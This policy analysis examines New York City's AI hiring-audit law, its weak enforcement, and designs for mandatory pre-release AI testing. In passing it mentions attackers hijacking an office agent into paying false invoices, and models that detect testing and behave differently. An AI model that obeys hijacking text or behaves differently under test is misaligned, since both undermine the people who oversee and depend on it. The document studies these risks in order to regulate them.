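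### Searching for audits as an applicant would

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit on a page the students didn't find, or carried one out and kept the results private to avoid legal trouble. A notice might also be missing from the website because employers can send notices by email or post instead.

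Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Compliance with the publication requirement could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

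Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost far more than the law's fines. An employer that estimated a 1% chance of paying the theoretical maximum fines would expect to lose only about $5,500 a year by not publishing.

### What the published audits contained

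Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Some of this software may only store applications, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance.

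Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. Wright and colleagues' results sound much better because 96% of the 386 ratios in their reports were above 0.8.

The two findings are compatible. An audit using all the city's categories has 23 ratios, three of which are 1.0 by definition because they belong to the most selected groups. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor could therefore accurately report that nearly all its ratios pass even if a critic had found a warning sign in most audits.

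It is also hard to tell whose hiring an audit describes, because an employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not have used the tool for similar jobs. Suppose a tool advances 50% of the 4,950 men and 48% of the 4,950 women who applied to the employers in a pool, a ratio of 0.96. Another employer then joins, and the tool advances 30 of its 50 male applicants and 15 of its 50 female applicants. That employer's own ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio, which it can publish as its audit result, only falls to 0.954.

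Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. This may be lawful, since the rule allows audits to pool data from several employers, but a reader who treated the reports as separate evidence would count the same applicants more than once.

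Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the data source was unclear in the rest. Employers may use test data if they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city has not defined that phrase or set standards for the test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores did not come from the tool, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool is biased.

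Other problems were clear breaches or errors. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although employers must publish that date. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible because the city's definition compares each group with the most selected group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

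### How missing demographic data can reverse a result

In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this data for far more applicants than they included. The city does not let auditors fill these gaps by inferring race or sex, for example from names.

The example tables in the city's rule show how much missing demographic data can matter. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule. The audit leaves out another 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. Under the method described earlier, which assumes that all of them could belong to one group, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

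A more realistic assumption is that Black people make up about 15% of the unknown group, or 38 people, the same share as among applicants whose race is known. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 170/428 divided by the white rate, or 0.77, which would still turn the pass into a fail.

Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. If the missing people could all belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could have been. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 and assume the worst case for how the tool treated the missing people, so they indicate how often a pass is uncertain rather than how often it is wrong.

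An auditor could reduce this uncertainty without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 120 of the 250 in the city's example. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 130 rejected people were Black and none of the 120 selected people were, so the ratio is 0.63. In the best case, all the selected people were Black and none of the rejected people were, so the ratio is 1.10. That range is still wide, but it is narrower than 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this selection rate, which the law does not require.

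### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that the agency had not designed or put in place an effective system, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

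Applicants would rarely complain even if the helpline worked perfectly. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know either. Even an applicant who knows about the tool can't see how much weight the employer gives it, and whether the law applies depends on that weight.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

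The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they don't show that about half of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 had published audits, and DCWP had found them through work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review can't show how many other employers failed to publish a required audit. It is better evidence about DCWP, because two teams looked at the same companies and reached very different results.

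DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since the agency had looked mainly at the few complaints it had received and at companies that had already published audit results. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

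Timko and Schmidt, who give the fullest of these accounts, write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law. DCI produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including most of the audits with ratios above 1. It could gain business from stricter enforcement, but its account of the Comptroller's findings agrees with the two law firms' accounts.

### What changed in 2026

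In 2026 DCWP gained more capacity, but the rules stayed the same. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. His strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will support complex, data-based investigations. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

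However, DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes new rules on hidden fees, pedicabs and funeral costs but no change to the rules on hiring tools. The agency's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still links to the 2023 rule and has no list of audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not amend the audit requirement.

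More staff could fix the complaint system and review audits more carefully, but the current rules would still leave two gaps. An employer can publish an impact ratio pooled with other employers' data instead of its own, and it can skip the audit if it gives the tool's score no more weight than an interview.

### What the public gained

In the law's defense, it produced public data that did not exist before. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset covering 22 vendors, which other researchers can use to compare tools and follow them over time. Much of the criticism came from these disclosures, as did the finding that low ratios appeared by race but never by sex alone. If the law had let companies file their audits privately, researchers could not have discovered that some of the scores came from a random number generator.

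More than half of the published audits had a ratio below 0.8, so employers did not publish only flattering results. The law also created a market for auditors and let them try out methods. It may have led some vendors to improve their tools before an audit, but there would be no public record of those improvements.

Employers with good results had more reason to publish than those with bad ones, which is a serious weakness in the data. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. Nobody collected comparable figures before the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

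It also did little for individual applicants. To use an audit to avoid employers with unfair tools, they would have to find it, understand it and be able to afford to turn down a job. They couldn't compare the tool with human recruiters either, since no law requires employers to disclose how biased their recruiters are.

### Which problems other mandates would share

The coverage problem arises because the law's definition depends on how much weight each employer gives a tool. The EU's AI Act would largely avoid this problem, because it classifies the ranking tool by its intended purpose and makes the provider responsible for testing. The problem could easily recur in American states. Colorado's new law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions, and Cunningham and Witt describe a similar standard in Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027. Connecticut drew on New York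 City's law but requires notices instead of audits, although courts may consider evidence that an employer tested its tool for bias.

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to measure gaps between groups but sets no limit on them. Illinois instead bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, under an amendment to its human rights law that has been in force since January 2026. The amendment doesn't require an audit, so an employer there can be liable for a gap it never measured.

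Weak enforcement is partly a local problem, since another city might have a helpline that works, but any mandate that relies on complaints will be hard to enforce if the people it protects can't see a breach. This would be worse for adversarial simulations than for bias audits, because an applicant can look for an audit on an employer's website, while an ordinary user of the office agent can't tell that its provider skipped a red-team test. A regulator that receives every report before release, as the EU's AI Office does for frontier models under the code of practice, at least knows which reports are missing.

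Missing demographic data would affect any audit that measures real outcomes by race, because applicants can decline to state their race. The EU's new Article 4a lets companies process such data under strict conditions, but they would still lack data on applicants who don't provide it. Matched-pair tests avoid this problem but are narrower.

The gaps in New York City's data on applicants' demographics may soon grow. The city's rule takes its racial categories from the federal form that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop collecting. Employers that no longer have to report these figures may stop asking applicants for them. The rule also defines a category as one "required to be reported" on that form, so it's unclear which groups an auditor would have to compare once the requirement ends.

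## How a testing mandate could be designed, and the case for and against it

New York City's law lets employers pick their own auditors and keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Anyone drafting a new mandate would have to decide whether to copy those choices and settle some questions the city avoided, such as how much of a system testers may see and how long testing may delay a release. Several recent American proposals include rules on these points, mostly for frontier models.

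### What triggers the duty

In June, Anthropic (2026) set out a detailed design in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The financial conditions spare small companies. But a small company that built an office agent on someone else's model would have no duties, and the required tests would not cover hiring bias or false invoices.

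A compute threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, warn in *Analyzing SB 27* that both limits apply only to models above 10²⁵ operations. They say a newly trained model below that threshold could probably outperform the older, larger models that companies could still use. A testing mandate with the same threshold would also exempt such a model.

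The simplest trigger for the ranking tool is its purpose, because an employer can't avoid the duty by giving the score slightly less weight. The office agent has no single purpose, so its trigger could be what it can do without a person's approval, such as paying a new supplier or deleting files.

### Who tests and who pays

A company that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests in its framework that a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that none would depend on a single client.

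But there may be too few evaluators to assign. Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that legislators had repeatedly tried to require independent AI audits, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. An early version of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, included annual audits, but the final version did not. Business groups opposing a related bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must use, and how to hold them accountable.

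California has since started to write those rules. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the governor signed two bills in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 that the bill did not itself require any audits. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, without waiting for a register.

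These audits mainly check whether a company follows the law and has suitable internal controls. An accountant could learn to do much of that work, but attacking a frontier model takes different skills. A state could therefore have plenty of registered auditors and still have too few red teams.

A rough calculation shows how a shortage of testing teams would affect a release gate. Suppose ten developers each release six covered models or updates a year, and each release takes a team six weeks to test. That is 360 team-weeks of work, enough to occupy about seven teams for the year. With only three teams, more than half of the releases would have to wait, or the teams would have to cut each test to about two and a half weeks.

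Evaluators have interests too. The Californian bill's sponsor, Fathom, hopes to become one of the bodies that the bill would authorise, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, which analyses a 2025 version of the bill. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, though these could make hiring harder in such a small field. One writer who contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier law, by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

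### Access and time

Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review, including a judgement of whether the company's redactions were appropriate. The company generally could not restrict the review's contents, except to protect confidential information. This would be a change from METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

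Another Californian bill, AB 1, would go further by placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies. Washenko (2026) reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official page for the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

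An embedded auditor could examine a model while only the company's staff were using it, before a release gate would apply. But auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. An auditor of the ranking tool would gain little from working at the provider's office, because employers hold the relevant records.

A mandate also needs a deadline for testing, and a rule for what happens if the testers miss it. If the company may then release the model, it has a reason to delay giving them access. If the release stays blocked, a slow or understaffed agency can stop a product without finding anything wrong with it. One solution is to let the company release the model at the deadline, but to pause the countdown whenever the company owes the testers access or information.

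### Pass marks and licences

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, by Saparning (2026), proposes a licence for each use of an AI system. A regulator would score the system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would approve the system only if every score met a minimum, which would vary by country and use. For uses that affect safety, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to exceed the minimum, so a small test would rarely be enough.

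Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so requiring a minimum score would favour dangerous systems unless the scale were reversed. The third-party score has the same problem. Adding up the test results also requires a regulator to measure very different harms, such as discrimination and job losses, on one scale from 0 to 100.

Other parts of the design are more useful. A regulator could approve a system with conditions, and suspend or revoke its certificate after a serious incident or drift. Each certificate would expire on a set date.

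Conditional approval suits the office agent particularly well because it can limit the damage from an attack, an option that a simple pass or fail leaves out. Suppose a determined attacker has a 20% chance of hijacking the agent within 100 attempts, and the agent can make one payment of up to $10,000 before anyone notices. The expected loss per attacker is up to $2,000. A $500 payment limit would cut that maximum to $100 without any change to the model.

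### Retests and penalties

Anthropic would require a new public report when a model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards, in one of the four risk areas. This rule is sensible for catastrophic risks, but it would not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A provider of an office agent should rerun at least a small set of stored test cases after every change, and retest the agent fully when it gets a new model, tool or permission.

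The framework's options for penalties include fining a developer, barring it from releasing further covered models until it fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, restricting a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first, or be allowed to act only on specific violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or its evaluator. If it could act only on those violations, the agency could not restrict a model it believed was dangerous when the developer and evaluator had both missed the danger and the paperwork was in order.

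### What a gate can cover in the two examples

The table gives one possible design for each running example.

| Choice | Ranking tool | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sold for ranking or filtering applicants | Can spend money, delete files or send private data without approval |
| Tester | Auditor assigned by the regulator | Red team assigned by the regulator |
| Funding | Levy on providers, based on sales | The same levy |
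| Access | The tool, its cut-offs and employers' records | The whole product, test accounts and details of its defences |
| Pass mark | A minimum impact ratio, with error rates where known; a lower ratio needs a justification | A maximum expected loss after 100 attacks |
| Time limit | 30 days | 30 days, or a few days for minor updates |
| Retest | Every year, and for new versions or very different applicants | For each new model, tool or permission |
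| After a failure | Fix it, justify it or limit sales to certain employers | Fix it, lower the payment limit or require approval |

Mandatory testing before release can work for the ranking tool's bias audit, because an auditor can count results for realistic applications before anyone uses the tool. It can also cover attacks by applicants, but not concept drift, since nobody knows before release how the job will change. For drift, a regulator can at most demand in advance a saved baseline, a monitoring plan and a contract that obliges employers to report how well their hires perform. Once the tool is in use, drift can be handled only through monitoring, backed by a power to suspend the tool.

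A pre-deployment gate can test the office agent against known kinds of attack and check basic limits on its payments. New attacks and unannounced changes to the underlying model need live monitoring and a quick way to switch the agent off. But if a model's weights are downloadable, its developer can't recall copies that other people already have. Monitoring would come too late, so any test that matters has to happen before release.

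### The argument for blocking unsafe models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he called for mandatory outside testing for the four risks and for a government power to block or reverse a release. A government agency could run the tests or authorise and inspect private evaluators.

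In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expanded this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This wait would cover some of the internal use that a release gate misses.

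The main argument for mandatory testing is that the least careful company can ignore voluntary rules. A developer that cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may lose customers to a rival that ran weaker tests. Mandatory testing before deployment would impose the same delay on both. It would also apply before any harm occurs, which matters most when the harm can't be undone.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because aviation regulators have decades of crash investigations to draw on, and an aircraft doesn't recognise a test flight and behave differently. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks, but argues that the risks have since become clear. They are better documented now, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's own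 risk report suggest that the ability to measure them has not kept up.

Anthropic's framework is also a weaker barrier to release than Amodei suggests in his comparison. The outside evaluator reviews a risk report that the company publishes every six months, but the framework does not require each new model to wait for that review. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale for months before an outsider assessed it. A stricter law would have to require the evaluator's report before release, which would require many more evaluators.

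### The argument for disclosure first

Ziosi and colleagues favour disclosure with verification as a way out of what they call an "evidence dilemma", the choice between regulating too early and regulating too late. California's governor made a similar point when he vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis, he accepted that "Safety protocols must be adopted" but objected to rules without an empirical basis.

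Disclosure has already produced useful evidence. New York's published audits revealed invented scores, and METR's reviews found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. A fixed pass mark would have given companies less reason to show how they reached their conclusions. Disclosure also needs fewer evaluators, because releases don't depend on evaluators finishing by a certain date.

But disclosure does little for people who are harmed before anyone reads the reports. According to a CalMatters commentary (2026), California's surviving AI laws rely on paperwork and audits that arrive long after the damage. This objection is especially strong for hiring, where a rejected applicant rarely learns why and can't get the job a year later. Verification can also be slow. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27's limits would start in April 2027, while independent checks of the reports on computing use would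 start only in October 2028.

Amodei differs from Ziosi and colleagues mainly over whether there is now enough evidence to write a binding rule. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before they allow its release, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, itself favoured transparency laws in 2025.

### Cost, delay and large firms

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use.

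There are few reliable public figures on what full audits cost, but the cost could fall hardest on firms that build custom tools. Suppose an audit of a ranking tool costs $50,000. A provider that sells one tool to 500 employers pays $100 per customer. A firm that builds a different tool for each of its 20 customers pays $50,000 per customer, and may have to give up the business.

This objection is much weaker against Anthropic's framework, which would exempt almost every small developer. It applies better to rules based on use, such as the EU's rules for hiring tools, which also cover small providers. Sharing test results between similar models could reduce the cost, although a small change to a model can affect its results. Exempting small models is also risky, since safety advocates have long warned that people can download such models and remove their safeguards.

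Some supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but opposes leaving them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even with small companies exempt, a large lab could gain if the law required the tests it already runs and ignored the risks it handles badly. That is a reason to keep developers from controlling the standards rather than to have no standards.

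Trade associations raise practical objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission proposed in SB 813 could not have enough expertise to judge standards for fields from health care to transport. The Business Software Alliance warned that a separate Californian regime would add to a patchwork of rules. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would address the patchwork by overriding state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, so it would replace state audits with federal ones.

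The shortage of auditors is a stronger argument for delaying a mandate than for rejecting one, because few people will train for the work unless a law creates demand for it. Legislators could set a start date two or three years ahead and require simpler tests in the meantime.

Colorado's repeal shows how opponents can defeat a mandate before anyone finds out whether it works. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that xAI sued, claiming that parts of the original law violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case. The repeal may leave those claims undecided, so other states with bias rules could face the same challenge.

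Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on liability instead of an approval regime. This could work for the office agent, because a company that loses $10,000 to a false invoice knows about the loss and can sue the provider. It works less well for the ranking tool, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the tool was biased. It also fails for very large disasters. A developer that has $1 billion and causes $50 billion of damage can pay for only 2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to be careful.

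### False assurance

Others doubt that today's tests can support any official approval, and the evidence in earlier sections gives them a strong case. Public test sets are too small to rule out rare failures, hiring tools can pass simple bias tests but fail realistic ones, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. A certificate based on such tests could lead a hospital or employer to trust a system it would otherwise have checked.

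Secrecy makes this worse. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said of the White House's unpublished testing framework that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Ibrahim objects to hidden tests rather than to testing in general, so publishing the framework would partly answer the complaint, but it would not fix a test that misses most failures.

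Whether a weak test does more harm than good depends on how people respond to a pass. Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe, and a test fails 60% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 unsafe and 810 safe ones pass, so about 4.7% of approved systems are unsafe, less than half the original share. But if approval leads people to use these systems for three times as many decisions, or to give them three times as much money to spend, the expected harm per system is about 40% higher than it would be without the test. The benefit of testing disappears once use slightly more than doubles.

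A legislator can limit how much a pass changes people's behaviour. Anthropic's framework says complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability, so companies would still have a reason to look for problems the test missed. A certificate could also state what the testers tried, how many attempts they made and what they did not test. Saparning's design is riskier here because insurers and buyers would treat the certificate as a licence that their software could check automatically.

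### Facts, and who bears the risk of error

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could in principle establish, such as how many unsafe systems a test catches, what an audit costs, how quickly the supply of evaluators could grow, and whether approval makes users careless. The size of the danger is also disputed. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", while Amodei thinks serious risks have already arrived.

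Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both AB 1 and the more aggressive SB 27, but would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly. Mowshowitz still has that fear, but now supports the bill because of a changed estimate of how soon AI might start to improve itself.

Other disagreements would survive even if everyone accepted the same facts. Let *p* be the chance that a system is unsafe after all the tests, *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe system, and *D* the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking the release does less expected damage if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

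*p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*)

Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is 5%. Someone who considers the harm 9 times as bad as the loss would release the system, because they would block it only if *p* were above 10%. Someone who considers the harm 99 times as bad would block it, because their threshold is 1%. More testing could change *p*, but it can't determine how they should weigh a wrongly rejected applicant against an employer's savings, or a small chance of a catastrophe against a delayed medicine.

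The two errors also hurt different people. Wrongly passing the ranking tool harms applicants who had no say in its use, while wrongly failing it mainly hurts the provider and its customers. If a test is inconclusive, a release gate puts the burden on the developer by keeping the system off the market until the developer can show that it is safe enough. Under a disclosure rule, the system goes on sale and the public bears the risk until someone can show that it is not safe enough.
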